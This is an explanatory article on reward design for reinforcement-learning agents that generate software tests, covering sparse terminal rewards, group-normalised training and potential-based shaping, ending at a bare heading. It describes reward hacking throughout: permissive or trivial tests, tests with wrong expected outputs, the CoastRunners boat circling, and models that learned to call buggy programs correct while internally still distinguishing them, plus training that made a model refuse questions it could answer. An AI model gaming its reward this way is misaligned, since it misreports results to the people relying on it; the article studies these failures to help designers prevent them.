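# Sparse final rewards, reward shaping and shortcuts in agents that learn to generate tests

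## Reinforcement learning, rewards and agents that write tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training procedure makes the agent more likely to repeat behaviour that led to high rewards. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train test generators, which are agents that produce tests, test inputs or failure scenarios for another system, called the system under test.

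Reinforcement learning is appealing for test generation because a computer can run a test and score it without human help. However, the only reliable score often comes at the end, after the test has run, and it may be zero for most attempts. Designers respond by adding smaller rewards along the way, but an agent can learn to collect those without finding any faults.

### Writing one test, step by step

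Suppose an agent receives a description of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged, along with a version of the function's code that contains a bug. The agent writes a test, runs it and gets a score. The standard vocabulary, which Murphy (2024) sets out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*, fits this case closely.

The state is all the information the agent has when it makes a choice, which includes the description, the buggy code and any part of the test already written. An action is one such choice. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. When the agent is a language model, the model itself is the policy, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. An episode is one complete run, from an empty test to the score.

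The designer decides how much of a test counts as one action. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, treat every token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action and give the reward at the end of the episode, when the model produces a stop token or reaches the length limit. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, treat the whole test, an input together with its expected output, as a single action. The choice makes little difference if nothing happens between the first token and the last. It matters more when an agent can run a draft, read the error message and revise, because the designer could then reward these intermediate steps.

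The return adds up the rewards from a given step onward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the ones that lie further off:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.13 if it is 200 steps ahead. A low γ makes the agent short-sighted. When episodes have a known length, the designer can set γ to 1, and Murphy's objective for language models has no discount. The value of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return from the start.

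### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

A terminal reward comes once, at the end of the episode. It can be positive, zero or negative: for example, +1 if the test exposes the bug, 0 if it runs but exposes nothing, and −1 if it does not run. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, so the agent gets no feedback on most of its actions. If an agent writes a 200-token test and receives only a terminal reward, the first 199 tokens earn zero, and the reward after the last token doesn't show which tokens mattered. Learning is even harder when the terminal reward is also nearly always zero.

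An intermediate reward arrives before the end, or for part of the goal. For example, the agent might earn a small reward when its draft compiles, or when the draft reaches a line of code that no earlier test reached. Reward shaping adds such rewards to the original one to speed up learning, but it can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping gives each state a score and uses the discounted change in that score as the added reward, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

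The footballer is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward without doing what the designer intended. A shortcut is a particular behaviour that earns reward this way. If the sorting agent earns a reward for each line its test executes, one shortcut is to call the function on a long list without checking the result.

Murphy treats a wrong reward and a sparse reward as separate problems. Designers of test generators tend to face both together, because the usual way to fix a sparse reward is to add more rewards, and each added reward can also be wrong.

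### How an update changes the agent

A policy-gradient method works directly on the policy's parameters. The current policy writes a test, and the scoring rule returns a number. For each token in the test, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this token becomes more likely in that state. The update moves the parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on the return, and the cycle starts again with the changed policy. Leaving out the discount, the rule is

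$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, π for the policy, η for the step size and b for a baseline.

If every test scores between 8 and 10, an update without a baseline makes all of them more likely, the 10s slightly more than the 8s, and sampling noise can easily swamp the difference. With a baseline of 9, tests that score above 9 become more likely and those that score below 9 become less likely. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, so it reduces noise without making the update less accurate. The formula includes the score but not how it was obtained, so the update makes whatever came before a high score more likely, including shortcuts.

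A common baseline is an estimate of the state's value from a second network, the critic, which the designer has to train alongside the policy. For a large language model that roughly doubles the time and memory. Group-normalised training does without the critic. Its common form is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, often about eight, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

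$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two tests out of eight get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the six others −0.58. A lone success in eight gets +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one, whether the test found a real bug or took a shortcut. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal. Every token in an answer also receives the same advantage, so the line that imports a library gets as much credit as the input that triggered the bug. Practical versions cap how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

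### Kinds of test generator

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides an executable test into a setup, an input or series of actions, and an oracle, which checks the outcome. Test generators differ in which of these parts they produce and in how long they wait for a result.

Language models that write unit tests produce all three. A unit test checks one function or method. In each episode, the model writes one test or one set of tests, and the outcome is known as soon as the test has run, often within seconds.

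A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and records crashes and other anomalies. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, distinguish fuzzing from test generation by its aim, which is to explore and find failures. An episode can be as short as changing one input and running the program once, with the outcome known immediately. But Liang and colleagues point out that a language model can also write the fuzzer's input generator. The generator then supplies inputs for many runs, and how good it is becomes clear only after the whole fuzzing campaign.

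Other agents use a simulator to search for failures in the system under test, such as the controller of a self-driving car. The agent might decide from moment to moment how a simulated pedestrian walks or how much noise enters the car's sensors. Each simulated drive is one episode, which ends in a collision or when time runs out. If the controller is competent, nearly every episode ends without a collision.

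Before a chip is manufactured, hardware engineers check its design with a testbench, a program that feeds signals into a simulation of the design and checks the signals that come back. An agent may write the whole testbench or choose the input signals one at a time. Either way, the full result is available only after the simulation finishes, which can take hours for a large design.

Agents that explore games or app interfaces have the most loosely defined episodes, each a session of taps, clicks or moves up to some limit. Each action depends on the screen that the last one produced. A crash is immediately obvious, but a wrong price on a checkout page is not. Liang and colleagues point out that reaching a screen demonstrates only exploration. An oracle is needed to decide whether the screen is correct.

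### What makes a test good

A test is valid if it runs and correct code passes it. A valid test is discriminating if at least some incorrect code fails it. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states both conditions for a test with input *x* and expected output *y*. The reference solution, a program accepted as correct, must return *y* on *x*, and the wrong program must return something else.

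Suppose the buggy sorting function drops duplicates. Four tests show how the two conditions come apart.

| Input | Expected output | Correct code | Buggy code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | passes | passes | valid, but misses this bug |
| [2, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] | passes | fails | valid and discriminating |
| [2, 1, 2] | [2, 2, 1] | fails | fails | invalid |
| [2, 1, 2] | [1, 2] | fails | passes | invalid, and endorses the bug |

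A scoring rule that runs only the buggy code cannot distinguish the useful test from the one that expects [2, 2, 1], because the buggy code fails both. Telling them apart requires a source of truth about correct behaviour: a reference solution, a written specification, a trusted set of tests or a person. Fuzzers and simulator searches often need less, since a crash or a collision is wrong under almost any specification. Their tests can still be invalid, however, as when a simulated pedestrian appears a metre in front of the bumper and no controller could have avoided the collision.

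The source of truth can also be misleading. For example, a reference solution may happen to keep equal items in their original order. Liang and colleagues note that a test that checks for this order may reject a valid program if the requirement doesn't specify it. Similarly, a description generated from buggy code can reproduce the bug.

Checking both properties requires a reference solution, a supply of wrong programs and a run of the test on each. Simpler scores require less, but they can give high scores to weak tests. Steenhoek and colleagues use a reward that doesn't require running the test. A test gets −1 if its syntax is broken, 0 if its syntax is correct but it lacks a chosen feature, such as an assertion, and +1 if it has correct syntax and the feature. This suits their aim of generating tests that follow good practice, but when the chosen feature is an assertion, a test asserting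 that 1 equals 1 would score +1. Coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or states that the tests exercise, does require running the tests. However, a test can execute every line of the sorting function without checking whether the original list is unchanged.

A good test agrees with the reference solution and makes buggy code fail, and an agent can exploit a reward that checks only one of these. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding only agreement with the reference solution leads to trivial tests. The extreme case is a permissive test, which nearly all code passes, right or wrong. If the reward only checks that buggy code fails, a test can earn it with a wrong expected output. *ATGen* prevents this by rewarding a caught bug only when the expected output is correct, though Li and colleagues also give separate credit for a correct output and for the right format.

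Rewarding only tests that are both valid and catch the bug makes rewards sparse again. Suppose three in ten of an untrained model's tests are valid, and one in ten of the valid ones catches the bug. Then only three tests in a hundred earn a reward, and a group of eight contains no success about 78% of the time. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) also describes a trade-off between the two properties, because correct answers are easy to predict for trivial inputs but tend to be hard to work out for inputs that break faulty code.

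### When a test becomes a reward

Tests can also be used to train other agents. A standard reward for a model learning to write code is 1 if its program passes every test in a set and 0 otherwise. When people have written too few tests, generated ones can supplement them. Li and colleagues propose *ATGen*'s tests for this purpose, and *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a trained tester to supply the reward for a separate code-writing model.

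A tester's shortcut can then distort the coder's training. In the earlier sorting task, suppose the coder is trained with group-normalised rewards. If the tester has learned to write permissive tests, all eight programs in a group may pass, in which case every advantage is zero and the coder learns nothing from the task. If the tests reject some wrong programs but accept the one that drops duplicates, that program earns the same reward as a correct one. A test that expects [1, 2] is worse, because it rewards the faulty program and makes the correct one less likely. A task is hackable if its tests accept at least one wrong solution. The coder can exploit such a task without any intent to cheat, because the update raises the probability of whatever passed.

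Designers can keep generated tests out of the reward for writing code. Xu and colleagues train a single model both to write programs and to test them, but they score its programs only on the tests that came with the dataset. They use the generated tests to train the model as a tester and to choose among finished programs, where a bad test can still lead to the wrong choice.

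## What theory says about rewards given only at the end

A test generator that gets only a terminal reward has no intermediate rewards to guide or mislead it. What it learns depends heavily on how often it succeeds by luck.

### The first success

Under group-normalised training, a group of attempts produces an update only if the attempts differ in reward. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

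$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula and notes that it is close to Gp when p is small. For eight attempts that each succeed 2% of the time, the formula gives 15%. The other 85% of groups take just as long to run, and their rewards have no effect on the policy.

The share of useful groups rises quickly with p. *DRIFT* (2026) puts it at 83% or more for success rates between 20% and 80%. At a 10% success rate it is 57%, and below about 8% most groups are useless. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that in practice, 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed tended to perform worse (r = −0.86). Weak models fail more often anyway, so the correlation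 doesn't show that the all-failed groups caused the poor results.

At a 2% success rate, 93% of the useful groups contain only one success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that this makes updates noisy because the push towards success comes entirely from one attempt instead of being averaged over several.

Drawing more attempts makes a success more likely, but at a 2% success rate it takes 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one. Some training procedures discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and keep drawing until they get a mixed one. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this leaves the expected effect of the reward per attempt unchanged. At the same 2% rate, getting one mixed group still takes about 54 attempts on average.

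### Long episodes

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of N states to illustrate why rewards are hard to reach in long tasks. At each step, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. Only the last state has a reward. An agent that chooses at random reaches it with probability 2^−(N−1), which for 21 states is about once in a million episodes. An agent tapping at random in an app would face the same odds if a bug appeared only after 20 particular taps, with two options each time and any wrong tap ending the episode.

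*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that in a chain like this one, the policy gradient and many of its higher derivatives can also shrink exponentially with the chain's length. The gradient is also close to zero when a policy is nearly optimal, so a small gradient can mean either that training is almost finished or that it has barely begun. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows that for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the learning signal from a final reward is exponentially small on long tasks, even when the model happens to succeed.

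A pretrained language model has better odds because it doesn't choose at random. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps about 12% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to about 1%. These figures assume that errors are independent, and actual success rates can be lower. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next. Their model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 57% of three-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 20% and 3.6%.

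Training only on chains of five problems, with a reward only for the final answer, did not improve performance on long chains. With the same reward, training on single problems first and then on chains of two, three, four and five raised accuracy on the longest chains to 9.8%. Motwani and colleagues also show theoretically that such a curriculum can need exponentially fewer samples than training at full length, and that it provides a learning signal comparable to that from rewarding every step. Instead of adding intermediate rewards, a designer with a sparse reward can therefore start with faults that the agent already finds some of the time.

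### When a minus sign makes no difference

Suppose the designer now scores failure as −1 instead of 0 in order to discourage it. If there are only two outcomes, group normalisation cancels the change. In the earlier example of two successes in a group of eight, rewards of +1 and −1 change the mean to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. In general, for any positive a and any b,

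$$\frac{(aR_j + b) - \text{mean}(aR + b)}{\text{std}(aR + b)} = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure also produce the same advantages. Under any of these schemes, the agent learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

The sign of the reward can matter if there is a third outcome, if episodes vary in length or if the algorithm handles rewards differently. If an algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 doubles the advantages but keeps their direction. The difference is much larger for an algorithm that uses raw rewards with no baseline, which updates only on successes when the rewards are 1 and 0, and only on failures when they are 0 and −1.

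### Learning only from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested these two halves of the signal separately. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. One version of the training updated the model only on correct answers, each scored +1. Another updated it only on incorrect answers, each scored −1. The researchers had to switch off reward normalisation, which would have turned every one of these one-sided rewards into zero. They then measured how often at least one of k attempts solved a test problem, for k up to 256. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of test problems, MATH and the harder AIME 2025:

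| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, training on incorrect answers alone came within a point of GRPO for single attempts and kept the original model's success rate over 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone improved the first attempt but lowered the success rate over 256 attempts by more than five points, because the model's answers became less varied. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, dropped rapidly, whereas training on incorrect answers alone kept entropy close to the original model's. The AIME results over 256 attempts are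 weaker evidence, since that test has only 30 problems and the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems.

The formula for the update explains the difference in variety. A reward of +1 raises the score of the token the model chose and lowers the scores of all the alternatives, including other good ones. A reward of −1 lowers the score of the chosen token and raises those of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. This works well if the right alternative is already fairly likely. Suppose the model gives one wrong token a probability of 60%, another wrong token 35% and the right one 5%. If it picks the first and gets −1, the score of the second wrong token rises seven times as much as the score of the right one.

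Later work supports the effect on entropy more clearly than the effect on accuracy. *EntroPIC* (2025) derives the entropy effect theoretically, and *EAPO* (2026) reports it in open-ended question answering. But Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that training on only one kind of answer was worse overall than training on both. It damaged one model's reasoning, and another model, trained only on its failures, ended up producing garbled text. Zhu and colleagues themselves saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of failure-only training. They recommend keeping both signals and giving successes a tenth of the weight.

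Variety is valuable in test generation because ten different tests catch more bugs than ten copies of one. Failure-only training also updates the model when every attempt in a group fails, which group-normalised training can't do. However, these maths models started with a success rate of 63% on MATH. If an agent succeeds only 2% of the time, penalising one failure would mostly make other failures more likely, because few of the alternatives are good.

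### Three outcomes and timid tests

Most test generators have at least three outcomes. Suppose a test that exposes a fault earns +1, a valid test that exposes nothing earns 0 and an invalid test earns −c. The agent can always play safe, for example by checking that sorting [1, 2] gives [1, 2], and collect 0. Or it can try a hard input, work out the correct output and expose the fault with probability q, and otherwise produce an invalid test. The hard test is worth more on average if

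$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when the penalty c is 1, and 0.2 when c is 0.25. An agent that would expose a bug in 40% of its attempts at a hard test should therefore never try when c is 1 and always try when c is 0.25. A heavy penalty thus teaches the agent to avoid hard tests. If some hard tests are valid but expose no fault, the condition for trying becomes q > cv, where q is the probability of exposing the fault and v is the probability of an invalid test. An agent with a 10% chance of exposing the fault and a 30% chance of writing an invalid test should try only if c is below a third.

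The same rule applies to a model that can answer a question or say "I don't know", and most of the research concerns that case. *TruthRL* (2025) notes that if wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both score −1, a group containing only these two gives the model no reason to prefer honesty. If there is no penalty, the model loses nothing by guessing. *KARL* (2026) found that a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else entirely suppressed admissions of ignorance. By the same logic, a test generator with c set to 0 would guess on hard inputs and write many invalid tests.

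Group normalisation can override the designer's choice of the failure penalty c. Che and colleagues show that once hard attempts are so rare that a group contains at most one, only the sign of that attempt's reward matters. In a group of eight where the other seven score 0, a lone failure gets a normalised reward of −2.65 whether c is 4 or 0.25, and a lone success gets +2.65. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and training encourages rare attempts only if they succeed more than half the time. Setting c = 0.25 is meant to make the agent attempt anything with a success rate above 20%, but training would discourage rare attempts that succeed 40% of the time. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this.

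Training on hard tasks can also teach a model to refuse easy ones. Che and colleagues trained a small language model to answer or refuse, on a mixture of questions where answering everything would lose points on average. In all three runs, the median probability of answering a separate set of questions that the model could answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The penalty for drifting away from the original model didn't prevent the collapse, because its effect weakens as the probability of answering approaches zero. During the collapse, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. The model had to choose between answering and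 refusing with its first token. A test generator makes no such single choice, so its collapse might be slower or less complete.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar threshold on bug finding. A model read a short Python function and either declared it correct or proposed an input on which it would fail. A valid counterexample earned r, the verdict "correct" earned b without any check, and anything else earned 0. If counterexamples succeed with probability p, looking for one has the higher expected reward when pr > b. Adding c to every reward in the test generator's case gives the same rule, with b = c and r = 1 + c.

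The prediction was fairly accurate on code, logic puzzles and maths questions. In seven set-ups, no run with pr above b ended with the model abandoning the harder answer. On code, both models ended up calling nearly every program correct when pr was 0.95 times b, and both kept finding bugs when it was twice b, though with only one run each. Too large a reward caused the opposite error, and when pr was three times b, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

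Some runs just below the threshold recovered because practice raised p. In one logic task, all four runs at 0.95 first lost most of their honest answers and then regained them as the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Four control runs, where the harder answer was rewarded at random with the same initial average, all collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding hard attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. For a test generator, that would mean starting with a small c and raising it later.

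### Discounts, step costs and early endings

When episodes vary in length, the sign of the terminal reward matters even if the only outcomes are success and failure. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of −1 counts as −0.74 if it is 10 steps away and −0.22 if it is 50 steps away, so an agent that expects to fail does better by stalling. If failure scores 0, stalling gains it nothing. A discounted positive reward for success favours finishing quickly.

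A penalty for each step discourages stalling, but it can easily be large enough to make giving up the better choice. Suppose each step has a penalty of 0.1 and the agent can end the episode at any time for a reward of −1, for instance by submitting a file that doesn't run. Without discounting, 50 fruitless steps add up to −5, so ending at once is better. This holds even if the agent is certain to find a fault at step 50, because the +1 for success only raises the total to −4. Giving up is better whenever success takes more than 20 steps. With a penalty of 0.01, 50 fruitless steps total −0.5 and a success at step 50 gives +0.5, and both are better than giving up. The total penalty over the longest episode that the designer wants to encourage has to stay below the difference between the reward for success and the reward for quitting.

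A bonus for each step has the reverse effect. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) used one when they trained an agent to use the tip of a microscope to lift single molecules out of a layer on a silver surface. The agent got +1 for lifting a molecule free, −1 if the bond between tip and molecule broke and +0.01 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.97. The team couldn't see where the atoms were through the microscope and so had little basis for judging intermediate steps, which is why they relied mainly on terminal rewards. They added the bonus so that the agent would return to paths on which it had got far before the bond broke.

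The bonus matters more than its size suggests. Each step raises the tip by 0.1 ångström, and a full lift takes about 140 steps. Discounted to the start of the lift, the final +1 counts as 0.014, while the bonuses along the way add up to 0.33. A break at step 20 counts as −0.56. Early in the lift, the return therefore depends almost entirely on keeping the bond intact and continuing to raise the tip. This does no harm here because every action raises the tip, so the agent can't collect the bonus without making progress. A test generator that earned 0.01 for every tool call could collect it by repeatedly opening the same file.

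The agent learned to remove molecules, but the rewards were only part of the reason. Standard training typically needed more than 150 episodes even in simulation, too many for a microscope tip that could change at any time, so the team had to add simulated experience and a way to spread information about failures more widely. They didn't compare runs with and without the bonus. They also tried an agent that stayed as far as possible from every earlier break, but it got stuck in dead ends and never freed a molecule. In this task, information about failure wasn't enough without some way of planning towards success.

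### Sparse and denser rewards in Super Mario

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how a sparser reward can backfire. It tested agents that had learned to play Super Mario Bros. under two reward schemes. The denser one gave up to +5 per step for moving right and a penalty for time spent. The sparser one gave +10 for each of five segments of the level, +10 for power-ups and +1 for defeating an enemy. Both subtracted 25 for losing a life. Because the sparser scheme offered less positive reward, the researchers expected the penalty for losing a life to weigh more and the agents to play more safely.

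After 20,000 episodes, the agents with sparser rewards were less safe in all but one comparison, probably because they had learned the game less well. Even after 40,000 episodes, none came close to the scores of action sequences found by a search program until very late in the level. The discount factor of 0.9 may have contributed, since it reduces a reward of 10 that is 50 steps ahead to only 0.05. The sparser scheme also added rewards for enemies and power-ups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Still, the larger relative penalty didn't make up for slower learning.

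### Gaming a final reward

Leinen and colleagues observe that poorly chosen intermediate rewards can induce unwanted behaviour, whereas sparse rewards do not introduce this bias. This is a good reason to prefer a terminal reward when the final check is sound. If the check is flawed, the agent can game it just as it would an intermediate reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward only at the end, and they rewarded the verdict "correct" without checking it, because a test can prove a program wrong but can't prove it right. Models that collapsed were earning this reward on buggy programs. In one of the logic tasks, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activations before training. After the collapse, it still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly in 92–99% of pairs, so the models still represented the difference even though they had stopped reporting it.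 When the researchers rewarded only answers with a valid proof, 90–99.5% of the answers stayed honest. This solution is possible in the logic tasks because both answers have proofs, but passing tests can't prove that a program is correct.

A check on the final answer can't distinguish a lucky guess from a solution. Tang and colleagues trained one of their models only on its own correct answers, and it learned to guess answers directly instead of reasoning step by step.

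A sparse reward can favour a shortcut if the shortcut is easier to find than a fault. Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts produce a test with a wrong expected output that the final check accepts, and 0.1% expose a real fault. The agent's first reward will then come from the shortcut about 95% of the time.

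## What theory says about rewards added along the way

Intermediate rewards can create a shortcut even when the final reward is sound. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each circle it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

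Klassen reduces the problem to a road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 in total, so without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

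OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a later case, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for making progress around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats but scored on average 20% more than human players. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. However, OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, with no separate reward for finishing the race, so the original reward was already wrong.

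### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor of the original task. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it.

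To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁ and so on to s_N:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) completes the argument for tasks that never end. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state approaches zero as the path grows, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Policies that were nearly the best therefore remain nearly the best.

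With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on Klassen's road, the agent still gains an extra 3 for each move forward, but it also loses an extra 3 for each move back. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any rewards.

Parr (2024), in the lecture *Shaping*, notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount factor γ out of the formula. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back again. With the correct formula, it gains 0.99 and then loses 1, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes a step later, so the two cancel. Without γ in the formula, it gains 1 and loses only 0.99 after discounting, a net gain of 0.01 that the agent could collect many times by repeating the trip.

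### When other added rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be safe in other environments, and a designer who knows enough about a task may be able to use one.

Suppose a test generator gets +1 for exposing a fault, and its designer adds 0.1 for any test that compiles. If the agent can reliably write a test that exposes the fault, the bonus does no harm, because that test earns 1.1 and a trivial one earns 0.1. But suppose that in a harder task, an ambitious test compiles 40% of the time and exposes a fault 5% of the time. Without the bonus, the ambitious test earns 0.05 on average, and a trivial test that always compiles earns nothing. With the bonus, the ambitious test earns 0.09 on average and the trivial one earns 0.1, so an agent that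 maximizes reward should write trivial tests instead of looking for faults.

Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping can remain the only added reward that is safe in all the environments still under consideration, even if the designer can rule out certain moves as impossible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) instead characterises every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in one given task. Jenner and colleagues' stricter result is more relevant to a test generator that has to work on thousands of different programs, because a bonus that is harmless on one program may be harmful on the next.

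### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Test generation happens in episodes, and when an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. It depends on the final state, and therefore on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show how this can change the best policy. An agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the reward of 100. But if it starts from a state with potential 0, shaping makes the two choices worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

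Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends an episode. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. Giving no shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the agent would keep what it had gained by then, and the states just before the end could differ in the same way. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. A state that ends one episode but comes in the middle of another needs zero potential only in the episode it ends.

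Coverage is a natural potential for a test generator. Suppose the potential is twice the coverage, rewards are not discounted, coverage starts at zero, and finding a fault earns a reward of 1. One episode finds a fault after covering 30% of the program, and another covers 90% and finds no fault.

| | Fault found, coverage 0.3 | No fault, coverage 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the fault | 1 | 0 |
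| Rewards for coverage | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total if the agent keeps the potential | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Taken back on the last step | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Total with a terminal potential of zero | 1 | 0 |

If the agent keeps the potential when the episode ends, the episode without a fault earns a higher total reward, so training can teach the agent to run as many lines as possible instead of seeking faults. If the terminal potential is zero, each episode's total reward is the same as it would be without the coverage reward.

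A smaller weight doesn't remove the problem. If the potential is half the coverage, no gain in coverage can outweigh a fault the agent is certain to find, but finding a fault is rarely certain. A strategy that finds a fault 30% of the time with 30% coverage earns 0.45 on average, and one that finds a fault 10% of the time with 90% coverage earns 0.55, so the agent would prefer the second strategy even though it finds a third as many faults.

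This rule also applies to constant rewards and penalties. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. This is harmless in an endless task, but in an episodic task it leaves a non-zero potential at the end. That is why the step costs in the previous section could make it best for the agent to give up.

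The potential also has to be a function of the state, so the state must record what the agent has already covered. If an app-testing agent's state contains only the current screen, the same tap earns a reward the first time and nothing the second time, and the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues handled a similar task, in which an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They added the flags collected so far to the state and based the potential on how many there were. A test generator would need to keep a list of the lines or branches covered, because a single percentage would be enough to calculate the potential but not to predict whether the next action will raise it.

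### Shaping as a first guess

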